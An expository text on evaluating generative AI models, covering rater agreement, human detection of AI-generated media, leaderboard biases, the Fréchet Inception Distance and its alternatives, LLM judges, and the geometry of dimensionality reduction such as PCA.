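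No model was significantly more diverse than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1. DALL-E 3 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 2.5 but not than any other model, and neither Imagen 2.5 nor Muse 2.2 was significantly more diverse than any other model.

This design measures variety in one attribute, which is narrower than agreement with a data distribution. A set scores well if it contains many colours of apple, whether or not real apples have those colours in those proportions, so the model that produced mostly caracals could do well. Small sets also often miss rare variants. If one real apple in twenty is yellow, a perfect model would produce no yellow apple in about two-thirds of its sets of eight (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Someone also has to choose the attribute in advance, and raters will not report a lack of variety in anything else.

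### Where raters disagree

Agreement is often much lower than in the study of apples and chairs, even among qualified people. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked six software engineers and computer scientists to compare conversations between a customer and an AI agent. All had experience of developing or using such agents. Three of them judged each of 150 pairs, choosing the conversation in which the agent was friendlier, communicated more clearly or resolved the problem better. They had to pick one and state how confident they were.

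The three raters were unanimous on 77 pairs and split two to one on the other 73, or 49%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time. In a split vote, only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, so any two raters agreed on average 51.3% + 48.7%/3 = 67.6% of the time. Chance agreement is about 50%, so alpha is (0.676 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.35. One panel of three had an alpha of 0.45 and the other 0.24.

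Raters agreed more when they said they were certain. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three said they were certain and 0.27 on the rest. But two raters who were both certain about 22 pairs gave opposite answers on seven of them.

A majority vote of three raters is more reliable than one rater, but agreement this low still limits what it can establish. Suppose every pair had a right answer, and each rater found it independently with the same probability. That probability would have to be about 80% to produce 67.6% agreement, and the majority would then be right about 89% of the time. A perfect automatic judge would therefore appear wrong on about 11% of the pairs. It is also doubtful that a right answer exists for friendliness, since customers want different things from an agent.

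How much raters agree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) had language models turn tables, weather data and charts into short texts. Three researchers from the project marked the errors in 240 of these texts and classified each as an incorrect fact, a statement that the data could not confirm, a misleading statement or something else. The alphas for their agreement on the number of errors were as follows.

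| Type of error | Alpha for single texts | Alpha for a system's average |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All types | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The three raters largely agreed about which systems made the most factual errors, and somewhat less about how many errors each text contained. On misleading statements, they agreed no better than chance, either about systems or about individual texts. One text describes vaccination in Thailand as rising from 0 people per hundred in February 2021 to 79.51 in September 2022. Both figures are correct, but the number had already reached 77.36 by March 2022. Readers might disagree about whether the sentence is a fair summary or misleadingly suggests steady growth.

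Alpha tends to be low for rare errors because there is little variation for raters to agree on, but this probably explains only part of the result. The language model GPT-5.1 checked the same texts and found 35 misleading statements and 53 "other" errors. The researchers agreed well about the "other" errors, even though these were almost as rare as misleading statements.

### Expertise, tone and length

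Experts are not always better raters than crowd workers, since a task may require a different skill from the one that makes them experts. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Seven instructors did little better than chance on questions about course material, and eight experienced peer reviewers struggled with surgical abstracts in their own field.

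Familiarity with AI writing seems to matter more than knowledge of the subject. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) compared two groups of raters on articles by people and by language models, matched by headline and length. Ordinary raters did about as well as chance, while five people who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate without any special training. A researcher who had used only the ordinary raters would have concluded that the models' articles were indistinguishable from human ones.

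Raters can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the output. A more careful check showed that the crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. The paper also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Developers train chatbots on such preferences, so they may be teaching the chatbots to sound sure of themselves.

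Length has a similar influence on voting leaderboards. Arena's organisers measured it in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) by adding terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *γd*)),

where *d* is how much longer A's answer is than B's and *γ* is how strongly voters favour length. The computer estimates *γ* from the votes along with the models' strengths. Length had a much larger effect than headings, bold type or lists, and several models changed places once the formula allowed for style. The correction has a cost, however. Some answers are long because they contain more useful information, and the formula cannot tell this apart from padding.

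Companies can also distort a leaderboard by choosing what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and could choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis, but choosing the highest of several noisy scores does inflate the result. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true rating. For a rating with an interval of plus or minus 7 points, that would inflate the score by about 7 points. New votes on the released model would gradually remove this inflation.

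### Whether people can still tell

Most recent experiments report accuracy, which is 100% minus the human error rate. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that pooled 56 studies of images, video, sound and text, with 86,155 participants. The average accuracy was 55.5%.

The best evidence of how people's ability to spot generated images has changed over time comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) also found that 165 website visitors were 54% accurate. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so that figure is weak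 evidence about generated images in general.

A much larger experiment with portraits had a very different result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 classify 20 faces each as real or generated, and average accuracy was 85%. The generated faces were versions of the real photographs, made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Participants had practised on four faces with feedback and had to recognise the work of only two generators, which probably made the task easier than spotting an arbitrary fake online. Accuracy fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties, so the human error rate for the same generators would have been about 12% if the researchers had recruited only the youngest group and about 34% if they had recruited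 only the oldest.

Results for voices vary as widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) notes that many studies find an accuracy of 60% to 80%, but that students in one experiment recognised a familiar professor's cloned voice only 37% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another experiment, in which listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

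Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 listening game with newer speech synthesis systems. Their 1,768 players heard one clip at a time, labelled it real or fake and immediately learned the answer. Accuracy on fake clips was 72.9% in 2021 and 71.2% in 2026, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis but have become more suspicious of real speech.

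Signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to give one answer, suggests that both changed. If *H* is the share of fakes that listeners call fake and *F* the share of real clips that they call fake, their sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The published figures give a *d*′ of about 1.21 for 2021 and 0.92 for 2026. Listeners who had only grown more suspicious would have caught more fakes as well, about 80% of them instead of 71%. The comparison is rough, because it pools all the players and the real clips came partly from different collections. Still, stable accuracy on fakes does not show that listeners' hearing has kept up. Clips from commercial systems were the hardest to detect, at 61.3%.

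For text, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues found that untrained people could only guess whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Many relied on grammar and style, and underestimated what the machine could do.

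### Comparing models once raters are guessing

A real-or-fake test becomes impractical for ranking models before raters are purely guessing. HYPE collected 3,000 judgements per model. Even if all were independent, two models near 50% would have to differ by about 2.5 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 19,000 judgements per model.

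Samples can also differ from the real data even when raters have an error rate of 50%. Müller and Choong ran a computer detector on the clips in their game, and it classified 94.5% correctly, compared with 68.7% for the players. Kim and colleagues gave their portraits to 19 AI models that can interpret images. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8%, more than four percentage points above people in their twenties. Such models cannot yet simply replace raters, because their answers can be unstable. When the researchers changed the labelled examples shown before the test, the average model's answer changed at least once on about a quarter of the faces, although some of this was random variation between runs.

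Training raters can make the test informative again. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing labelled examples raised people's accuracy on generated images from 42% to 56%, and on real ones from 78% to 82%. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw a series of paired texts and picked the human one in each pair. Those who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate and better at judging when they were likely to be wrong. Many participants had begun with false beliefs, for example about how rigid AI writing is.

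Training improves raters' accuracy only to a limited extent. Clark and colleagues tried three short training methods, and the best raised accuracy only to 55%. Players of the listening game improved for about 20 rounds and then levelled off. Useful cues can also change with each new generator, so *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target. Scores from panels trained at different times may therefore not be comparable.

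Researchers can also ask raters narrower questions. Raters who cannot tell whether a poster is generated can still check it for spelling mistakes, and those who find a weather report convincing can compare its temperatures with the data. Such questions often have correct answers, so researchers can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. But the questions cover only the flaws that researchers thought to ask about.

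Raters' preferences can rank models long after raters can no longer tell generated samples from human ones, which is one reason leaderboards rely on preferences. But the preferences no longer measure fidelity. The readers who could not identify AI poems rated them higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty. A model that reproduced the distribution of human poems exactly would win only half its comparisons with them, so a model that wins more often must be producing a different distribution.

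## Testing automatic metrics against human scores

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a model, so developers rely on automatic metrics in between. To test a metric, researchers choose several models, collect a human score for each, compute the metric for the same models and correlate the two lists. Each model provides only one pair of numbers. Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, while Spearman's, *ρ*, compares only the two rankings. Both range from −1 to 1. Many image metrics measure a distance from the real data, so low values are good, whereas a high human error rate is good, which makes −1 the ideal correlation between such a metric and the error rate.

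### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard metric for generated images. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-V3, and record each image's feature vector from the last pooling layer, shortly before the network chooses a class.
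2. Average the real feature vectors to get the mean *m*ᵣ, and calculate their covariance matrix *C*ᵣ, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Do the same for the generated images to get *m*₉ and *C*₉.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets:

FID = ‖*m*₉ − *m*ᵣ‖² + Tr(*C*₉ + *C*ᵣ − 2(*C*₉*C*ᵣ)^½).

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the spreads, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Their sum is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with these means and covariances.

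With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A model with the correct standard deviation and a mean of about 0.64 gets the same score, even though only the first model has lost variety.

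Heusel and colleagues tested FID on celebrity faces that they had damaged with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, or partly replaced with unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, and they concluded that it was consistent with human judgement. But this test compared FID with the strength of the damage, not with ratings of generative models. Researchers went on to use FID to rank good generators, which is much harder than seeing that a face behind black rectangles is worse than a clean one.

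FID also uses only the means and covariances of the feature vectors. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, drew two clearly different pentagons of points for which the Fréchet distance is exactly zero. They also treated real photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, as if a model had generated them. A random 10,000 of them had an FID of 4.13, and 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. A program that stored those 50,000 photographs would therefore get an excellent score.

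### A first comparison with human error rates

Zhou and colleagues compared FID with the human error rates from their HYPE test. The truncation trick raised the error rate for StyleGAN's FFHQ faces from 19.0% to 27.6% but worsened their FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Across all six face models, the Spearman correlation between FID and human error rate was −0.029, or practically zero.

The near-zero correlation between FID and the human error rate is weaker evidence against FID than it appears. FID reflects the variety lost through truncation and the human error rate does not, so both rankings could be right. With only six models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8.

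The result depends heavily on one model, the StyleGAN trained on CelebA-64, which had the best human score and by far the worst FID, at 131.7. Without that model, the published figures give a correlation of −0.8. Its FID may be a mistake, since it ranked second among the four CelebA-64 models on KID, a related metric that uses the same network. The published scores for four models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, also give a correlation of −0.8. Zhou and colleagues print this correlation as 0.6 and give −0.8 for another metric, precision, but they appear to have swapped the two. On five classes from ImageNet, they found a weak correlation of −0.28.

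### Forty-one models and a thousand raters

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2023, using 41 models trained on four datasets: 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ faces and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. They based their real-or-fake test on HYPE's untimed version. Each of the 1,036 participants judged images from one model, practising on 40 images and then classifying 200 more, half of them real. At least 25 people judged each model, and all the participants together gave more than 207,000 responses.

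Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, had significantly higher human error rates than every other type of model on three of the four datasets, and were level with GANs on the fourth, FFHQ. FID still ranked many diffusion models below GANs. The ImageNet results are listed below, with the best FID first.

| Model | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
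| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| Mask-GIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL-2-guided | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID but the lowest human error rate. Pearson's correlation between FID and human error rate in the table is 0.37, so models with worse FIDs tended to look more realistic. Most of this correlation comes from the last row, DiT-XL-2-guided. It is the same model as DiT-XL-2, with a setting that makes its images more realistic but less varied, and Stein and colleagues included it to study that effect. Without it, the correlation is about zero, so FID still fails to predict realism.

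Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to Inception. They made heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these parts were usually outside the face in portraits and on a single object in bedrooms. This makes sense for a network that learned to name the main object in a photograph. They then used the same formula with DINOv2 in place of Inception. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images by giving matching features to different views of the same picture. Its heatmaps covered more of the image.

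*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting correlations with the human error rate for the same benchmark, excluding one of the bedroom models. SimCLRv2 is another network trained without labels.

| Dataset | Inception-V3 | DINOv2 | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.96 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | −0.76 | 0.52 |
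| LSUN-Bedroom | −0.15 | −0.93 | −0.54 |
| FFHQ | −0.61 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

Replacing Inception with DINOv2 largely restored the correlation with human scores on ImageNet and bedrooms. FID already worked well on CIFAR-10. On FFHQ, DINOv2 was no better than Inception, and with nine models neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The results for SimCLRv2 show that learning without labels does not by itself make a network suitable for these metrics. The distance formula mattered much less than the network, since Stein and colleagues found that FID and KID ranked the models almost identically when they used the same network.

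### Whether the raters were at fault

Stein and colleagues considered three other explanations for the mismatch between FID and human judgement. The first was diversity. If the most realistic models produced little variety, FID would be right to penalise them. To check, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. It starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* images, where each image has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is

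Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If four images are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If all four are completely different, each eigenvalue is ¼ and the score is 4. Two pairs of duplicates score 2. Three copies of one image plus one different image score about 1.75, because the set is less balanced.

They calculated the Vendi score separately for each ImageNet class, using 100 images at a time. With DINOv2 features, real photographs averaged 15.9, DiT-XL-2 14.2 and its guided version only 5.6. GigaGAN's diversity was further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' was, yet its FID was better than most of theirs, so a lack of diversity cannot explain FID's ranking. A weakness of the Vendi score is that it also depends on the feature network. When they applied it with Inception features to 50,000 images from all classes, the guided model scored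 highest, above the real photographs.

Raters might also have mistaken unusual images for fake ones, which would be unfair to models that produce more variety. Stein and colleagues therefore gave each real test image a rarity score, which is high when the image lies in a sparse region of the real data, and compared it with the share of raters who had called the image fake. There was no correlation on ImageNet or FFHQ. On bedrooms the correlation was about 0.1 and disappeared after they removed the 6% of real images that raters most often called fake, some of which were computer-rendered rooms. Removing images based on the raters' answers would weaken almost any correlation, so the results for ImageNet and FFHQ are better evidence.

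The third possibility was that the models with the best DINOv2 scores were copying their training data. For each generated image, Stein and colleagues measured the pixel distance to the closest training image and divided it by that training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. A very low ratio suggests a copy. They found that most CIFAR-10 models had produced exact copies, but they found no conclusive evidence of exact copies on the other three datasets. Three automatic metrics for memorisation were unreliable. Two of them gave nearly the same results when the training images were replaced with test images, which the models could not have memorised.

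### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

A good metric can correlate poorly with human scores because the scores are noisy. Suppose each model has a true score *T*, the average that an unlimited number of raters would give it, and a study observes *O* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is random error. The reliability of the observed scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between models:

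reliability = Var(*T*) / Var(*O*).

The correlation between *T* and *O* is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, a metric that reproduced the true scores perfectly would correlate at only √0.64 = 0.8 with the observed ones. A metric with an observed correlation of 0.72 would correlate at 0.72/0.8 = 0.9 with the true scores. Doubling the number of raters would halve the error variance, which would raise the reliability to 0.78 and the perfect metric's observed correlation to 0.88.

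Noise in the human scores cannot explain FID's failure on ImageNet. The human error rates there have standard errors of about 1.5 percentage points, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points. This gives a reliability of roughly 0.94, which limits a metric's expected correlation with the human scores to about 0.97. The limit is much lower for verdicts on single items, such as the PADMÉ conversations on which raters often disagree.

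### Image metrics in 2026

FID is still arguably the most widely used metric, according to Vashist and colleagues, but many papers now report others beside it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), for example, uses FID, KID, the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, and CMMD. KID and CMMD add the average similarity between pairs of real images to the average similarity between pairs of generated images, then subtract twice the average similarity between real and generated ones. They do this without treating the feature vectors as a Gaussian cloud. KID uses features from Inception, and CMMD uses features from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. Ristori and colleagues found that CMMD's correlation with the human error rate was −0.98 on bedrooms but only −0.20 on FFHQ.

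A metric's scores can depend on the exact version of the network it uses. *GPIC* (2026) compared five generative models using eight versions of DINOv2, and the average correlation between two versions' scores was 0.85. The network should also be independent of the model under test. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* treats CMMD as the more independent metric for one image generator because that generator works with DINOv2 features.

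Developers can also train a model to lower the metric directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) did this with the Fréchet distance and reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, lower than the 0.85 of Vashist and colleagues' 50,000 real photographs. Its images improved, but a lower FID does not guarantee better images. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a noise pattern that visibly damages generated images yet lowers their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. One response is to combine several networks in a single metric, as *Representation Fréchet Loss* proposes.

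Other metrics report fidelity and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball drawn around a real image's feature vector, where each ball reaches to one of that vector's nearest neighbours. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated ones. Vashist and colleagues found that these balls can be too large. Precision stayed at 1.00 as they added increasing noise to 5,000 images. They propose measuring fidelity by the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and diversity by the distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. The fidelity distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as they increased the noise.

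The human evidence is older than many of these metrics. Ristori and colleagues published their comparison in October 2026 but used the models from Stein and colleagues' 2023 study, so their results cannot show how well the metrics rank current generators.

### Language models as judges

FID compares sets of images, so it cannot be used to check whether one poster contains the right words or whether a summary is accurate. For such questions, researchers increasingly use a language model as a judge. They give it the sample and a set of criteria, and it returns a score, a preference or a list of errors. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues turned the requests in their collection into more than 72,000 checks of layout and meaning. A model that can interpret images marks each check as passed, failed or unknown.

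To validate a judge, researchers have people grade some of the same samples and measure the agreement. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, used the language model GPT-4o to grade descriptions of scientific charts. The human graders agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, and Spearman's correlation between their ranking of the models and GPT-4o's was 0.80. When there are few models, small differences in ranking change this correlation a lot. If a judge's ranking of five models differs from the human ranking only by two swapped pairs of neighbours, the correlation is 0.80. A high correlation between rankings also doesn't show that the judge grades individual samples correctly, because its errors may average out.

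In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) review further problems with LLM judges. The judges' verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions and the language of the text, and their preferences can be circular. The team instead trained small models to mark texts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness to the source. Each model always gives the same text the same mark. GPT-4.1 graded about 564,000 texts for training, and people graded another 8,617 for the final test.

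They report an agreement of 0.84 between the human raters and 0.90 between GPT-4.1 and people. These figures overstate the agreement because the index compares the differences between marks with the largest differences the scale allows, and the human marks averaged 4.3 out of 5. Two raters who each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every text would score about 0.97 on this index, although their alpha would be close to zero.

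### Metrics that inherit human errors

A metric trained on human judgements, or chosen because it matches them, may reproduce the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes largely average out, so a trained metric can be more accurate than the individual raters it learned from. Mistakes that raters share are a larger problem because they don't average out. The crowd workers in Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study missed more factual errors in assertive texts. A metric that learned to miss the same errors would agree with them more closely, and validation against their scores would wrongly count this as an improvement.

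The reliability ceiling can expose some of this. If human scores have a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a metric that correlates with them at 0.9 across many models must be matching some of their errors as well as the true scores. This can happen if the metric learned from the same ratings. Testing it against new raters solves that problem unless they share the old raters' bias.

The objection is weaker for the realism of pictures meant for people, because human perception is the standard there. Stein and colleagues also did not train DINOv2 on their raters' judgements, although they chose it from nine networks partly because it agreed with those judgements. A drawback of this choice is that the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features still gave the guided DiT model a very strong score, although its images had only about a third of the variety of real photographs. Stein and colleagues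 acknowledge that the metric emphasises fidelity more than diversity. They also leave open whether it works for medical images or other scientific data.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing metrics on samples with known faults. Heusel and colleagues did this early on with damaged images of faces, and the noise pattern in *AdvFD* exposes a fault in FID without human ratings. To test a language model that judges summaries, researchers could insert false statements into accurate texts, some worded confidently and some hesitantly, and count how many of each the model detects.

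## Why two dimensions are too few, and what PCA leaves out

Metrics such as FID use all 2,048 entries of a feature vector. A scatter plot represents each item with two numbers, so it must distort many of the distances between items. Some of this distortion comes from the geometry of the plane and affects every method, while the rest depends on how a method computes the two numbers. PCA uses a simple calculation, so its distortion is the easiest to trace.

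### Distances that do not fit on paper

Suppose a dataset contains four kinds of cell, all equally different from one another. Three of them fit on paper as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point at the same distance from all three has to sit above the paper, forming a pyramid. In any flat arrangement of four points, the longest distance is at least 41% greater than the shortest (a square achieves this minimum), so a viewer would wrongly conclude that some kinds of cell are more alike than others. In general, *D* dimensions can hold at most *D* + 1 points that are all equally far apart, so ten equally different classes need nine dimensions.

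Nearly equal distances are common in data with many dimensions. Take two items whose *D* values are all independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared difference between the items in any one dimension averages 2 and has a variance of 8. Over *D* dimensions, the squared distance therefore averages 2*D* and has a standard deviation of √(8*D*). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative spread:

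√(8*D*) / 2*D* = √(2/*D*).

For points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates of equal variance, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points, divided by its mean, is 1.0 in two dimensions but only about 0.045 in 1,000. Among 10,000 such points in 1,000 dimensions, the largest distance between any two is only about 1.3 times the smallest. Dots on a flat page cannot be spaced this evenly. If no two of 10,000 dots are less than a millimetre apart, some pair must be at least 99 millimetres apart.

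Statisticians call this effect distance concentration, and it is not limited to data that follow a bell curve. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decline in relative spread for Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, once all are put on the same scale. An item's nearest neighbour ends up almost as far away as a typical item. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) concludes that searching for nearest neighbours becomes meaningless as dimensions increase, with any of three common distance measures.

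That conclusion is too strong for most real data. Suppose the items belong to two groups whose averages differ by half a standard deviation in each of 1,000 dimensions. The squared distance between two items averages 2,000 within a group and 2,250 between groups. The unsquared distances differ by only about 6%, but the gap of 250 is about 2.5 times the random variation in squared distance, so an item's closest neighbours will nearly always come from its own group. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) makes the general point that neighbour relations can remain accurate even when noise dominates the distances. Real items also tend to vary in far fewer ways than the number of values used to record them. Most of the variation among handwritten 7s might come from slant, thickness and a few other traits, although each scan has 784 pixels. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021)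 notes that many datasets have such a low intrinsic dimension, which greatly reduces the concentration of distances.

Small differences between large distances can thus carry real information, but a flat plot shows them poorly. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied multidimensional scaling to 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into feature vectors of 768 numbers each. Multidimensional scaling arranges points so that the distances in the plot match the distances between the full vectors as closely as possible. The plot was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure, because the full distances were all similar and no arrangement in a plane could reproduce them.

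### Keeping only the neighbours

People who use two-dimensional plots often answer that a plot need not reproduce every distance, as long as items that are close in the full data stay close and the others stay apart. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, investigate how many dimensions this weaker goal requires. They represent a dataset as a graph, a network with a link between every two items that count as neighbours. A layout preserves the graph to degree α if some threshold distance *r* satisfies two conditions:

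- Any two neighbours are less than *r* apart.
- Any two items that are not neighbours are at least α*r* apart.

With α = 1, a reader could recover the graph exactly by linking every two points less than *r* apart. With a smaller α, some non-neighbours may be closer together than some neighbours. The definition doesn't otherwise restrict the distances between non-neighbours, so a layout can distort them freely.

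Even this goal can be impossible to achieve in a plane. Suppose one item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. For example, a fairly average face might resemble six distinctive faces that do not resemble one another. With α = 1, all six points must lie within *r* of the central point but at least *r* from one another. Any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so only five can fit.

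Snoeck and colleagues generalise this crowding argument. For at least 82 items, they prove that all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs need a dimension of at least

(log *n* − 2 log 2) / (2 log(8/α)),

where *n* is the number of items. The fraction of exceptions is at most 2^(−*n*/5). Because the bound grows with log *n*, no fixed number of dimensions can be enough for typical graphs of every size.

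However, this theorem constrains plots of ordinary size very little. With 10,000 items and α = 1, the formula gives about 1.9. The bound is also on doubling dimension, which differs from the number of axes. The doubling dimension of a space is the smallest whole number *d* such that 2^*d* balls of half the radius can cover any ball. Covering a disc takes more than four half-size discs but never more than eight, so a plane has a doubling dimension of 3. The bound exceeds 3 only when a dataset has more than 2²⁰ items, about a million. It is weak because it applies to every kind of space, including many that nobody could draw.

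A much stronger result holds for ordinary Euclidean space, which includes the plane of a flat plot. Snoeck and colleagues cite and sharpen a 1989 theorem by Reiterman, Rödl and Šiňajová that, for α = 1, most graphs of *n* items need about *n*/15 dimensions. For 10,000 items that is more than 660 dimensions, so a flat plot cannot represent most of them.

But "most graphs" are not much like the neighbour graphs of real data. In a typical graph on 10,000 items, each item has about 5,000 neighbours, chosen as if by coin tosses. Programs that draw plots usually link each item to a few dozen others at most. If every item has the same number *k* of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows at most in proportion to *k*² log *n*, far more slowly than *n*/15. (The constants in this theorem are large. For 15 neighbours and 10,000 items, the formula gives more than the 9,999 dimensions that are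 always enough, so it describes the growth but gives no practical figure.)

In real data, two items that resemble a third often resemble each other, which makes crowding less severe. The frames of a slow video form a chain that fits on a line, and groups whose members are all neighbours of one another, with no links between groups, can shrink to separate dots. But Snoeck and colleagues find that even in graphs with pronounced clusters, the number of dimensions needed typically still grows with log *n*, unless nearly all the possible links within each cluster are present. They leave open what share of the neighbourhoods in a real dataset could survive in two dimensions. The theorems give good reason to expect losses, but researchers have to measure how large the losses are in any particular plot.

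### How PCA builds its plot

PCA does not try to preserve neighbours. It looks for the flat view of the data in which the items are most spread out. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, found that scientists outside computer science use simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, although the latter two are popular in biology and medicine. The calculation has five steps:

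1. Centre the data. Subtract each variable's average from all its values, so that the average item lies at zero.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix *C* of the variables, as in the second step of FID.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *C*. These are the directions *v*, each of length 1, for which *Cv* = λ*v*. The number λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along *v*. The direction with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance among all directions perpendicular to the first, and so on.
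4. Project each item onto the first two components. If *m* is the average item, the item *x* gets the coordinates (*x* − *m*)·*v*₁ and (*x* − *m*)·*v*₂.
5. Report the explained variance, which is the share of the total variance that the plot keeps: (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …).

The components come from eigenvectors because the variance along any direction *v* of length 1 is *v*ᵀ*Cv*, where *C* is the covariance matrix, and this is largest for the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. No other linear map to two dimensions keeps more variance or allows the original values to be reconstructed with less squared error.

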